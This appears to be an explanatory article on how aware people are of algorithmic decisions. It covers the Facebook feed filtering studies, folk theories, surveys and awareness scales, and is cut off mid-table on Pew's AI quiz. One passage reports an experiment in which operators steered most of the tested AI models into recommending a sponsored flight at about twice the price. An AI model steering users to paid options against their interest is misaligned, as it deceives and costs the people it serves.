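# How aware people are of algorithmic decisions made for them and about them

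## What it means to be aware of an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision is a selection, ranking, score, price or action that software produces with little or no human judgement in each case. Social media companies use such software to order posts, and lenders use it to score applicants. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, now book trips and buy goods for their users. For more than a decade, researchers have studied what people know about algorithmic decisions, mostly under the name "algorithm awareness".

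A hypothetical nurse, Ellen, scrolls through Facebook on the bus, where software has chosen which of her friends' posts to show her and in what order. Her email provider's spam filter sends a message from her son's school to the junk folder. At lunch she reads that a bank has turned down her application for a car loan because a scoring program rated her a poor risk. In the evening she asks an AI agent to find and book a hotel for her sister's wedding, and it does. If a friend asked her that night how many decisions software had made for her or about her that day, she might well count only the hotel booking, because she asked for it.

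### Four kinds of awareness

Ellen's knowledge of her day has four parts. *Awareness of existence* means knowing that a kind of system is in use, for example that companies filter feeds. *Awareness of application* means knowing that such a system acted on oneself on a particular occasion. *Awareness of operation* means knowing roughly what information the system uses and what it favours. *Awareness of extent* means knowing how many decisions software makes in one's life, and which ones.

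People can know that algorithms are used for a type of decision without knowing whether one was used in their own case. Ellen knows that banks use credit scoring, but she cannot tell from the letter refusing her loan whether a program or a loan officer turned her down. Her general knowledge of banks therefore gives her nothing to dispute about her own refusal.

With the spam filter she has the opposite trouble. Once she finds the school's message among the junk, she knows that the filter acted, and on which message. She has no idea what set it off, which might have been the attachment, the sender's address or an exclamation mark in the subject line. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, asked in what situations people become aware of algorithms at all, and some of her cases have this shape. One of them, which *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent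 Everyday Applications* (2020) recounts, involved users who were drinking a cup of coffee when an advertisement for the same brand appeared in their feed. They suspected that something had profiled them, and could only guess how. (It might also have been chance, which is part of the difficulty.)

A person can also understand one system well and have little idea how many others there are. Suppose Ellen has worked out that likes and comments make a post more prominent, so she comments on her sister's photographs to keep them appearing in her feed. She may still never have wondered what determines the order of a list of hotels.

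People don't necessarily acquire these kinds of awareness in a fixed order. A statistician may know in detail how credit scores work without knowing whether one decided her own application. Someone who believes that computers run everything has a view about how widely algorithms are used, probably an exaggerated one, but no view about how they work.

People can also be confidently wrong about how a decision was made. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* cites a study of fitness app users who knew that their workouts had been chosen for them but thought that a human had done it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, describe Facebook users who blocked friends who were new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the software was showing the pictures so often because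 other users liked them. They also describe teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed that the feed favoured commercial words. Researchers call such an informal explanation a folk theory, whether it is right or wrong, and people act on it either way.

Research does not always distinguish these kinds of awareness. *Examining the Impact of Algorithm Awareness on Wikidata's Recommender System Recoin* (2020) uses a definition from Hamilton and colleagues that combines existence and operation. They define algorithm awareness as how far people using a particular service know both that it uses algorithms and how those algorithms function. The Wikidata paper acknowledges that the term's scope remains unclear. Eslami and colleagues separate an algorithm's existence from its operation, and questionnaire designers make a similar distinction between awareness and knowledge.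 Application and extent get less attention, though they matter most to someone who wants to challenge a refusal or wonders whether she has left too much to an algorithm.

### Three relations between a decision and a person

According to the description of *Understanding and Designing for User Expectations of Algorithmic Media*, a University of Michigan research project on news feeds, many users do not know that "algorithms are making decisions on their behalf". This common phrase fits Ellen's hotel, fits her feed less well, and does not fit the bank's refusal at all.

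A *principal* is the person or body for whom someone or something else decides, and whose purposes the decision should serve. *Delegation* means that a principal hands a decision to someone or something else, with authority to make it. The legal definition is stricter. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" that an agent shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything, so a booking program cannot meet the second condition. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a looser definition suited to machines, in which delegation means assigning a task together with authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome.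 Under both definitions, the principal has to hand something over.

**Decisions made at a person's request.** When Ellen tells a software agent to book a hotel, she is the principal. She has expressed a wish, and the booking binds her to pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts this effect on the principal's legal position at the centre of agency between humans. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes terms for giving such authority to software: the user can revoke it, the agent represents her and does not become a new account holder, and it can do only what her account and her instruction already allow. The proposal would cover only her use of the account through an automated proxy.

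Software that acts for a user does not necessarily serve only that user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have mostly pictured an agent with one user and a set of tools. An agent that negotiates a bill or buys from a vendor also deals with a counterparty, and being helpful to that counterparty can cost the user money. The operator, the firm that deploys the agent, may have its own interests too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator gently steered twenty-three leading AI models towards a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price, and most of them recommended it. A traveller in that position knows that she delegated the search but not that the operator influenced the result.

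People do not always ask an algorithm to make the whole decision. *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (Sood, 2026), published on 27 August 2026, describes hotel booking in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The user describes a trip, receives a list of options, picks a room and pays. The software decides which options she sees, and she makes the final choice. Search Engine Journal's *Google Starts Rolling Out Hotel Booking In AI Mode* noted that Google's announcement did not explain how the options are ordered.

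**Decisions a firm makes for a person by default.** Facebook filters Ellen's feed without her asking. The company decides what the software should favour, so it is the principal. Ellen benefits to the extent that pleasing her also suits the company. The filtering also affects people who post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that recommender systems largely determine who hears a person speak online.

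Signing up is a kind of request, but a weak one. She asked to see what her friends post, and it is less clear whether accepting a service also means delegating every unnoticed choice inside it. In the law on human agents, under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal only if the agent has disclosed the material facts, and only for a specific act or for acts of a type she could reasonably expect. If feeds had to meet that standard, a user who did not know that the filter existed could hardly have consented to what it favours.

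Defaults differ in how far the firm's interest departs from the user's. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) offers a test, written with AI assistants in mind, for when a developer has a conflict of interest. A developer has one if it optimises for engagement while controlling what users get, even if no one is harmed, but not if it optimises for signals that track user benefit. The test's premise, that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, is open to dispute, but the test still separates two systems that Ellen never asked for. She and her email provider both want her inbox to be usable, while Facebook wants her attention, which she may prefer to give to something else.

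Some algorithmic decisions about a person are made for someone else. In the loan refusal, the bank is the principal. It delegated the judgement of risk to a scoring program meant to protect it from bad loans. Ellen is the subject of the decision, like a job applicant whom an employer's software screens out. Neither of them has delegated anything, so asking whether they know how much they have delegated makes no sense. They may instead need to know that software judged them and on what grounds.

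An earlier classification is similar to this one. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) summarises Kerr and Earle's division of predictions into three kinds. Consequential predictions show a person possible outcomes to help her decide. Preferential predictions offer what she is likely to want. Preemptive predictions limit her access without giving her a choice, and often without her knowledge. Feeds are mostly preferential and loan screening mostly preemptive. But Kerr and Earle sort predictions only by what they do to a person's options. An agent that favours a sponsored option can present exactly the options she seems to want while working partly for the sponsor, so we need to ask separately who the principal is.

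### Hard cases

Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, looks like a service to the viewer. It involves two decisions: whether to keep playing and what to play. If Ellen switches it on while she cooks, she has asked for both. If the platform switched it on and she never touched the setting, both are defaults, even though she could turn it off. Under the Restatement, authority begins with something the principal expresses, and leaving a setting alone expresses very little. Autoplay is also unusual because viewers can't miss it. Ellen sees the next video start every time, but she may overlook that stopping used to be her decision.

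A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to build and adjust an investment portfolio. The client makes a clear request by answering questions about her goals and her tolerance for risk, and the program trades for her. Suppose the firm earns more when it puts her money into certain funds. Her instruction covers the regular rebalancing, but the firm chooses which funds the program may consider, and she may never learn that anyone made that choice. The Restatement's rules for human agents give a reasonable standard even where they may not apply as law. Under these rules, an agent may not use the position to gain a material benefit from a third party unless the principal knows the material facts and agrees. The service therefore includes both decisions the client asked for and decisions the firm made on its own, so it is inaccurate to call all of it "hers" or "the firm's".

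People sometimes follow a recommendation without thinking about it. Every morning, Ellen takes the route her map application suggests. Formally the decision is hers, but the ranking of routes is itself an algorithmic decision, and if she always takes the top one, the ranking determines her route. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They apply it to AI systems that take orders, but it also describes Ellen, even though the software is supposed to be her assistant. She has not formally delegated the choice and would probably say that she made it herself, so awareness of extent is hard to establish by asking.

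A bank might have a clerk review a program's score before deciding on an application. If the clerk always follows the score without judging the individual case, the program has in effect made the decision. Frequent agreement does not prove this, because a careful clerk would also agree with a good score most of the time. Cases where the clerk had a reason to disagree, such as a recent promotion that the score did not take into account, are better evidence. To establish that clerks exercise judgement, the bank would have to show that they look for such reasons and have the time and authority to act on them. An applicant who is told that "a member of staff reviewed your application" may be misled about who decided, even if the statement is accurate.

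### Why such decisions are hard to notice

Users see what the software selected but seldom what it left out. To show Facebook users the difference, Eslami and colleagues had to build a separate application, FeedVis. It collected the posts that had appeared in a participant's feed, along with every post by their friends that the participant was allowed to see. It then displayed the full set in one column and the posts from the feed in another. This took so much processing that the researchers limited it to a week of posts or less. Without such a tool, a user would have to visit every friend's page and check which posts had appeared in their feed.

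Without that comparison, a user can explain a missing post in many ways that don't involve a filter. Participants who did not know about the filter thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Even someone who suspects a filter struggles to test this, because changed search results may reflect a new algorithm or the user's own activity, according to the University of Michigan's project description. Hamilton and colleagues add that each person's feed is different, changed settings may take a while to have any effect, and providers keep updating the software, so a user cannot even confirm that the same process ran on two visits.

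Some of the concealment is deliberate, because companies want to protect their intellectual property and make their products effortless to use. Eslami and Karahalios (2017) observe in *Investigating Users’ Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* that this can hide the system's existence as well as its details. Many designers consider a seamless interface good design. People then tend to discover the algorithm when it fails, as Ellen does when the school calls to ask why she never replied.

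A person can look through the folder where her spam filter puts rejected emails. If a bank refuses her application, she knows about the refusal but cannot see the score behind it or the applications that passed. If an AI agent books her a hotel, she has a confirmation but no record of the hotels it rejected. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why this last gap is hard to close. The principal, who delegates the task, knows too little about the agent's abilities beforehand and may be unable to tell how well it did the work afterwards. The law requires a human agent to use reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to have, but it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent "knows", and so what it ought to have told her.

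Users can sometimes close part of the gap themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective user instruction cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of forty-seven on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The instruction is only a sentence or two long (about thirty tokens), but a user has little reason to type it unless she already suspects that the answer includes paid recommendations.

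## Whether social media users know their feeds are filtered

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, found that 62.5% of the people they interviewed did not know that Facebook left anything out of their News Feed. They report that Facebook launched the feed in 2006, that about 864 million people looked at it every day by September 2014, and that the software filtering it drew on close to 100,000 factors.

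### The question about Sarah

The researchers recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and set quotas so that gender, age, ethnicity and income roughly matched the US population. All but one used Facebook every day. The interviews took place in 2014 at the latest, since the paper appeared in April 2015 and includes a follow-up two to six months after them.

The interviewers did not want to reveal that an algorithm filtered the feed, so they asked each participant to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had posted something all her friends could see. They then asked whether the post would appear in the participant's own feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed posts they would have liked to see, and why. Twenty-five people expected Sarah's post to appear. "I bet it would be on my News Feed," one said. The other 15 said it might not, because Facebook did not show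 everything.

The 25 users attributed the gaps in their feeds to themselves or their friends, not to Facebook. They blamed missed posts on their own scrolling or rare visits, and believed they could still go back and find them. If a friend's posts never appeared at all, they tended to think the friend was the reason.

This second mistake became apparent when the interviewers opened FeedVis, which listed shown posts and all posts in separate columns. Another FeedVis screen sorted friends by the share of their posts from the past week that had appeared in the feed. "Rarely shown" friends had at most 10% of their posts shown, and "mostly shown" friends had at least 90%. Eleven of the 25 participants discovered they had been wrong about particular people. Seven had assumed that those friends did not post. One had thought that a silent friend had closed her account because of family trouble. The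 participant whose words became the paper's title had taken a friend's absence from the feed to mean that they weren't close.

Nineteen participants, including some who had known about the filter, reacted with dissatisfaction or anger when they saw what they had missed. Over the session, 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering, often because many of the missing posts were likes, comments and birthday greetings between friends that were irrelevant to them. FeedVis also let participants rearrange the results. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but switched only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden". The researchers took the 43% figure as a sign that the algorithm did not account for how strongly people felt about which friends should appear. Participants may also have categorized some friends by how close they were, without considering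 what those friends posted.

### What 25 people out of 40 can establish

Suppose the 40 had been a random sample of Facebook users. Let p be the observed share (0.625), n the number of people (40) and z the multiplier for 95% confidence (1.96). Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This comes to 0.614 ± 0.144, or roughly 47% to 76%, so even a perfect random sample of this size would not have settled whether most users were unaware.

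The sample also wasn't random. The participants were volunteers who lived in one area, and 21 of them studied or worked at the University of Illinois. People at a university might know more about software than the public does, in which case the true share of unaware users was higher, but 40 interviews are too few to correct for that. The researchers call their results suggestive and hope that later research will use experiments with a control group.

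Later writers have often been less careful. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* cites evidence that "only a minority" of Facebook users realise an algorithm guides their feeds. A decade on, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) still relies on the study to describe social media algorithms as often invisible to users, though it gives the sample size.

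### What went with awareness

The 15 who knew had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others. One of them had about 900 friends and felt that she or he saw only 30. Seven had reasoned that so many people post so much that something must be sorting it. Only three had heard about the algorithm from other people or from the news. (Some had come to it by more than one route.)

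Eslami and colleagues found that aware participants opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about 7 for unaware participants. The standard deviation for the aware group was 34, so a few very heavy users pulled its average up, but everyone who visited more than 20 times a day knew about the filter. All 15 aware participants also posted at least occasionally, while some unaware participants only read.

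All 15 participants who knew about the filtering had used at least one of Facebook's controls over the feed, such as hiding a post or changing the sort order. The six participants who had never used any of these controls were all unaware of the filtering, as were 19 who had used them.

The clearest divide concerned people who ran a Facebook page or group. There were seven, and all of them knew. Facebook gives page managers statistics on how many people each post reached, and anyone who sees one post reach many more followers than another is likely to wonder why. (The paper's table gives settings a larger test statistic than page management, 14.14 against 4.23. Recalculating from the counts in the text gives the same two numbers the other way round.)

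Years of membership, number of friends and the share of friends' posts that appeared in users' feeds made no visible difference to awareness. The researchers concluded that people learn little from exposure alone and that, without outside information, "active engagement is required". With groups of 15 and 25, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of long membership. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Changing a setting may reveal the filter, but people who already suspect one have a reason to look for settings, and several aware participants said they had started manipulating their feeds because they knew about the filter.

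### The follow-up

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all 40 participants, and 30 replied. Of these, 83% reported changing how they used Facebook. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends' posts, for example by holding back likes because a like would affect what they saw later. Three used Facebook less, and one stopped altogether. She was the woman who had thought she wasn't close to her friend, and she wrote that she felt lied to.

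Participants ended up more satisfied than their first reactions suggested they would be. Of the 30, 24 were as satisfied with the feed as before or more so, and six were less satisfied. One participant explained that getting no response to a post now felt less like a snub.

The 83% figure should be read with some caution because the question about behaviour gave examples of possible changes, such as liking more posts, which made it easier to say yes. Nobody checked the answers against actual use, and there was no control group who had never seen FeedVis. The paper also mentions nine people who reported no change in their usage. Out of 30, that would leave 70% who changed, not 83%, so the count seems to depend on what qualifies as a change. Most respondents probably did change something, at least for a while.

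### A different question and a different share

Another study from 2015 seems to have found the opposite. Rader and Gray asked Facebook users whether the News Feed showed them every post their friends made, and 73% felt that some posts were hidden from them, according to *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, an IntoTheMinds blog post that compares the two studies. Only 37.5% of the Illinois participants had known about the filter.

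*Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes* (2019), a review of research on how algorithms shape what people see, describes a survey by Rader and Gray. About 500 users answered yes, no or maybe and then wrote a paragraph explaining their answer. The explanations fell into four overlapping types. About 80% of respondents described signs of curation, typically a friend's post that they had seen elsewhere but not in their feed. About 45% speculated about how an algorithm might work. About a quarter thought that friends controlled who saw their posts, and about 20%, whom Rader and Gray called passive consumers, had no idea.

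Someone who believes the friends explanation can count as aware in one study and unaware in the other. Suppose Ellen, the nurse from the previous section, believes that her cousins restrict their posts to a closer circle. Asked whether her feed shows everything her friends post, she says no and is counted in the 73%. Asked about Sarah, whose post is open to all her friends, she says that of course it would appear. She bases both answers on whom her friends choose to share with, and has no algorithm in mind.

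Unlike the Sarah question, Rader and Gray's question also suggested to people that they might be missing posts. Someone who had never thought about it could remember hearing late about a cousin's engagement and answer "maybe" or "no" on the spot.

A fairer comparison with the Illinois study would use the 45% who speculated about an algorithm. In the Illinois study, 15 of 40 participants were aware, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 53%, so the two studies may not disagree. The comparison is still rough, because some respondents who knew about the algorithm may not have written about it, and because IntoTheMinds puts the share who speculated about automatic curation at only 20%, possibly after confusing them with the passive consumers.

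Noticing that they had missed posts did not necessarily turn people against Facebook. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (2020) summarises Rader and Gray as finding that over 60% implied the feed had made them miss friends' posts, yet still trusted the algorithm's priorities. The 2020 paper itself studies posts from friends on the Chinese app WeChat, which reached users without any automated curation. WeChat users were therefore right to expect to see whatever their friends posted there, but the same expectation would have been wrong on Facebook, which showed no sign on screen that it was wrong.

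### Ten theories of the feed

Once people know or suspect that something selects the posts they see, they start to form theories about how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami and others, 2016) describes the folk theories that came up in interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they were shown alternative versions of their feeds. The Quartz article lists all ten theories, with participants' own words for each.

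| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more a user interacts with a friend, the more that friend appears |
| Global Popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than photos or videos |
| Narcissus | Friends who resemble the user, such as members of the same club, appear more |
| Original Content | A user's own photo travels further than one shared from another page |
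| Control Panel | The user's settings, and the posts she has hidden, shape the feed |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | Friends who post constantly crowd out the others |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and can work out things like a user's politics |
| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some of each friend's posts at random |

Not all of these theories require an algorithm. A person could hold the theory of Loud and Quiet Friends without knowing anything about filtering, because friends who posted constantly would have filled the screen even if Facebook had shown every post in chronological order.

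The Eye of Providence theory is doubtful for another reason. One man took friends' "very liberal posts" as a sign that Facebook had detected his own leanings. It may have, but he might also just have liberal friends. The 2019 review discusses a study by Bakshy and colleagues (2015), which separated the algorithm's effect on the political news people saw from the effects of their choice of friends and clicks. The algorithm reduced users' exposure to the other side's news only moderately, and most of the narrowing came from the users themselves.

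When asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants used only two of the theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One participant, asked how to make a cousin's post appear, answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

A folk theory can be useful even when it is wrong. Quartz cites a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home heating. Some people wrongly think of the thermostat as a valve that lets in more heat the further they turn it, but in some cases they use less energy than people with the better theory. Similarly, a user who comments on her sister's photographs to keep them in her feed needs to be right about little beyond the effect of commenting.

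DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), found that people usually piece together their folk theories of how feeds work from several sources, and that these theories change over time. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram and had them arrange cards to show how they thought the platform chose an audience for their posts. Most produced a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The task doesn't show that participants already knew about the algorithm, because ranking the cards requires assuming that the platform has an order of priority.

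Researchers have also found folk theories beyond small groups near universities. For *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people and used a further sample of 1,547 to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

### Surveys since 2018

By the late 2010s, researchers were asking more about how feeds worked than about whether a filter existed. In 2017 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism held 13 focus groups with news readers in four cities. Price (2017) summarised the results for a publishers' trade body in *consumers demand increased tech platform transparency*, reporting that people were familiar with recommendations but seemed mystified about what data went into them and how the platforms used it.

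The following year the Pew Research Center asked US adults on Facebook whether they understood why their feed included certain posts and not others. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports that about half said they did not. The Benton Institute's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* gives the figure as 53%, including 20% who said they did not understand the feed at all well. The question told respondents that Facebook includes some posts and leaves out others, so it could only measure whether they thought they understood the selection, and someone confident in a false theory would have counted as understanding it. The 53% is therefore not the share who did not know about the algorithm, though people sometimes quote it that way.

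More recent figures on existence come from rural Nebraska. In the summer of 2025 the University of Nebraska–Lincoln mailed a 14-page questionnaire to 6,745 households outside the state's main cities and received 943 replies. Nebraska Rural Poll's *Algorithms* (2025) gives the shares who were "very" or "completely" aware of three uses of algorithms in online media:

- to tailor content to them: 67%
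- to prioritise some content above other content: 65%
- to recommend content to them: 63%

On each item, 14% of respondents said they were not at all aware and 9% said they were only slightly aware. The oldest respondents were far less aware than the youngest.

These numbers probably overstate what people knew before the survey. The questionnaire stated each fact and then asked respondents how aware of it they were, and it can be a little embarrassing to answer "not at all" about something one has just read. Only 14% of households replied, and those that did may have been more interested in public affairs than their neighbours. The stated margin of error of three percentage points does not account for either problem. On the other hand, the poll could understate awareness among social media users. It sampled households, whereas nearly all of the Illinois participants used Facebook daily, so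 some of the Nebraskans who knew nothing about algorithms may not have had a feed.

A survey of teenagers from the same year seems less reassuring. The consumer group Euroconsumers questioned 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, and published the results in 2026. According to the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)*, 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Yet 57% said algorithms kept them online longer than they intended, and half thought algorithms saved them time and showed them relevant content.

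People can know that an algorithm chooses what they see and still not notice it at work. A fifteen-year-old can explain to her grandmother that an app chooses her videos, then watch forty of them without thinking about the choice. She lacks awareness of application, which means knowing that the software is acting on her at that moment. The 42% may include some teenagers who had never heard of feed algorithms, but the published summary doesn't separate them from the rest, and the figure should not be treated as measuring the same thing as the 62.5% from Illinois.

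A small study of young adults had similar results. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had participants compare a feed that maximised engagement with feeds curated in other ways. The participants took the existence of an algorithm for granted and believed that it relied mainly on engagement. One said that the feed showed what users had "interacted with most", and another mentioned search history. This is the Personal Engagement Theory of ten years earlier, and it now seems to be common knowledge in this group. The study is small and covers young social media users, so it doesn't show how widely others share that knowledge.

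### Is ignorance of the filter still common?

Much of the drop from 62.5% unaware in Illinois to 14% in Nebraska about ten years later may be due to differences in the questions. When Rader and Gray surveyed people in 2015, only about 20% had no idea why posts might be missing. In Nebraska, 23% were "not at all" or "slightly" aware. So when the questions gave people a hint, the share with little or no awareness was about the same at both ends of the decade, although the populations differed a great deal.

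Awareness probably did grow somewhat. If the Illinois participants, who were 18 to 64 years old, were representative, at most about 53% of users their age knew about the filter. In Nebraska, at least 63% of every age group under 65 claimed to be very or completely aware of recommendation algorithms. Part of that difference must come from people's readiness to give a flattering answer. Asking a large random sample of today's users the Sarah question would show how much, but only on a service where friends' posts still make up the feed.

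On this evidence, people who don't know that software filters their feeds are now a minority of users, concentrated among older people, and may already have been a minority in 2015. It is harder to track how many people understand how the selection works, because Pew measured people's confidence in their understanding and the folk theory studies collected beliefs without scoring their accuracy. Users who know that engagement affects their feeds understand more than those who blame a relative for missing posts, but they still can't tell why one post appeared and another did not.

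Even less is known about whether people realise *how much* the software decides. In the 2026 study, participants who were most satisfied with their feeds also tended to feel in charge of them, and one wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content." This is partly true, since users choose whom to follow and their clicks train the system, but it leaves out the ranking. *The Ranking Effect* suggests that people favour posts near the top without being aware that position influences them. The Illinois participant who felt that 30 of 900 friends got through was trying to estimate how much the filter removed. The Nebraska poll's questions on awareness did not ask for such an estimate, so a respondent who was "completely aware" of algorithms might have believed that algorithms chose a tenth of what she saw, or nearly all of it.

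## How awareness is measured

Respondents in the Nebraska poll could call themselves "completely aware" of algorithms, but no one checked what they knew. Other researchers have tested people's knowledge, compared their answers to two related questions, or asked them to predict what a program will do.

### Rating one's own awareness

The simplest method is to ask a single question. In a study of Norwegian internet users published in 2021, Gran, Booth and Bucher asked respondents to rate their own awareness of "algorithms being used to present recommendations, advertisements and other content on the Internet". This kind of question takes seconds to answer and fits into any national survey. If the wording stays the same, researchers can also use it to compare groups or track changes over time.

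A person's self-rating doesn't show whether it is accurate. Ellen, the nurse from the opening section, might rate herself highly because she knows about her Facebook feed. Her brother knows about the feed and has also noticed that hotel lists and adverts vary from person to person, but he gives himself a middling rating because he has begun to realise how much he can't see. The question also combines recommendations, advertisements and "other content", so a low rating doesn't show which of them a person has missed. As in Nebraska, respondents also learn from the question that algorithms do these things.

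A longer questionnaire can at least separate the topics. Zarouali and colleagues developed the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness Scale, or AMCA scale, in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021), and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It has 13 statements about a named platform, and respondents say how aware they are of each one, on five steps from "not at all aware" to "completely aware". The statements fall into four dimensions, which Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, set out with examples. For Netflix they would run roughly like this:

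| Dimension | Items | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | 4 | Other people see different films on Netflix from the ones I see |
| Automated decision-making | 3 | Algorithms need no human judgement to decide which films to show me |
| Human-algorithm interplay | 3 | The films that algorithms recommend to me depend on my online behaviour |
| Ethical considerations | 3 | The recommendations can reflect human prejudices and stereotypes |

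With separate scores, a researcher could find that people feel sure YouTube filters what they see but don't know that their own clicks affect the filtering, a difference the single Norwegian item can't show.

The Turkish version, tested on 414 undergraduates at one university, had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. This statistic measures how closely people's answers to different items agree, and its maximum is 1. The result is good, but alpha can also be high when each person ticks the same box for every item, or when the answers reflect consistent confidence rather than knowledge.

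The AMCA scale has no way to separate the two, because it presents every statement as a fact to be aware of. Anyone who claims complete awareness 13 times gets the top score. Some of the statements are also debatable. Engineers decide what a recommendation program should favour, so a well-informed respondent might hesitate over the claim that it needs no human judgement and end up with a lower score than someone who has never thought about it. (The Turkish translators found "human judgments" difficult for their own reasons, and brought in a linguist and two measurement specialists to settle the wording.)

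### Questions with right and wrong answers

An algorithm literacy scale developed in Germany in 2019 uses test questions instead of the ratings used in the AMCA scale. Its developers wrote 46 items, tried them on 331 people, and gave the best 32 to 1,041 German internet users, with quotas for age, gender and education. The final scale has 11 items on awareness and 11 on knowledge. The awareness items ask what algorithms do and which products rely on them, with examples such as product recommendations and smart speakers. The knowledge items ask how algorithms work and what consequences they can have for users. People could always answer "I don't know", which earned no point.

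The developers chose their items with *item response theory*, a set of statistical models that estimate how able each person is and how hard each question is from the same pattern of answers. They used the simplest version, the Rasch model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability that a person answers an item correctly, θ is the person's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. On the awareness half of the test, respondents' average ability was 0.33 and item difficulties ranged from −1.44 to 1.26. A person of average ability therefore had about an 85% chance of answering the easiest item correctly and a 28% chance on the hardest.

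If the model fits, people who answer different sets of items still get comparable scores, and researchers can replace an item without starting again. They will need to do this because the original pool treated film production as an area that does not use algorithms, which is no longer a safe answer to mark as correct. The model also helps researchers remove useless items. In the trial, 97% of people knew that algorithms do not use "our dreams" as data, and a question that almost everyone gets right can't distinguish between them.

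On average, respondents answered 6.2 of the 11 awareness items and 5.1 of the 11 knowledge items correctly. The same people would have scored lower on harder items, so the awareness score does not mean that Germans were aware of 56% of the algorithms around them. The developers were reluctant to publish norms because a quota sample only approximates the population.

### Why a test needs items without algorithms

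The dreams question did not work as a test item, but the idea behind it was sound. A hypothetical test lists ten products that all use algorithms and asks whether each one does. Ellen recognises eight of them. Her colleague Tom believes that computers run everything and answers "algorithm" every time, so he scores ten out of ten and looks fully aware.

A longer test adds ten things that involve no algorithm, such as a printed magazine and a glass thermometer. Tom says "algorithm" to all of these too and scores 10 out of 20, the score expected from tossing a coin. Ellen gets one of them wrong and scores 17. Subtracting the share of false alarms from the share of correct detections makes the difference clearer, giving Tom 100% − 100% = 0 and Ellen 80% − 10% = 70%.

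Neither the Norwegian question nor the AMCA scale can catch Tom. The German developers did include items without algorithms, yet their own validation suggests that the problem did not go away completely. To check whether test scores predicted anything outside the test, they gave the 1,041 respondents three practical scenarios:

- Respondents saw six pictures and clicked on those that showed an application of algorithms. A search result, a satellite navigation screen, a weather forecast and an autocorrect menu counted as right. A remote control and a journalist conducting an interview did not.
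- They saw a YouTube page with a music video by a German folk singer and predicted what autoplay would show next, for example another song by the same singer or one by a male US rapper.
- They advised a man who had bought a trekking backpack and could not get rid of adverts for trekking gear. Deleting cookies was a useful answer, and restarting the computer was not.

People with higher scores did better on the YouTube and backpack scenarios and were more likely to click on the four correct pictures. But they were mostly no better at avoiding the other two pictures, and they were slightly more likely to be wrong about the remote control. The developers suspect that these respondents were thinking of smart televisions, which do recommend programmes. That may well be the reason, but a high score may also partly reflect a readiness to see algorithms everywhere, and two pictures are too few to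 decide between the explanations.

### Pew's six questions

The best-known quiz comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions in December 2022. In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) report that 30% got all six right, 38% got three to five and 31% got two or fewer. Most respondents recognised AI in fitness trackers (68%), customer service chatbots (65%), product recommendations (64%), security cameras that spot a stranger at the door (62%) and playlist recommendations (57%).

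Spam filters were the hardest. The question read: "When using email, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| The service categorises an email as spam (correct) | 51% |
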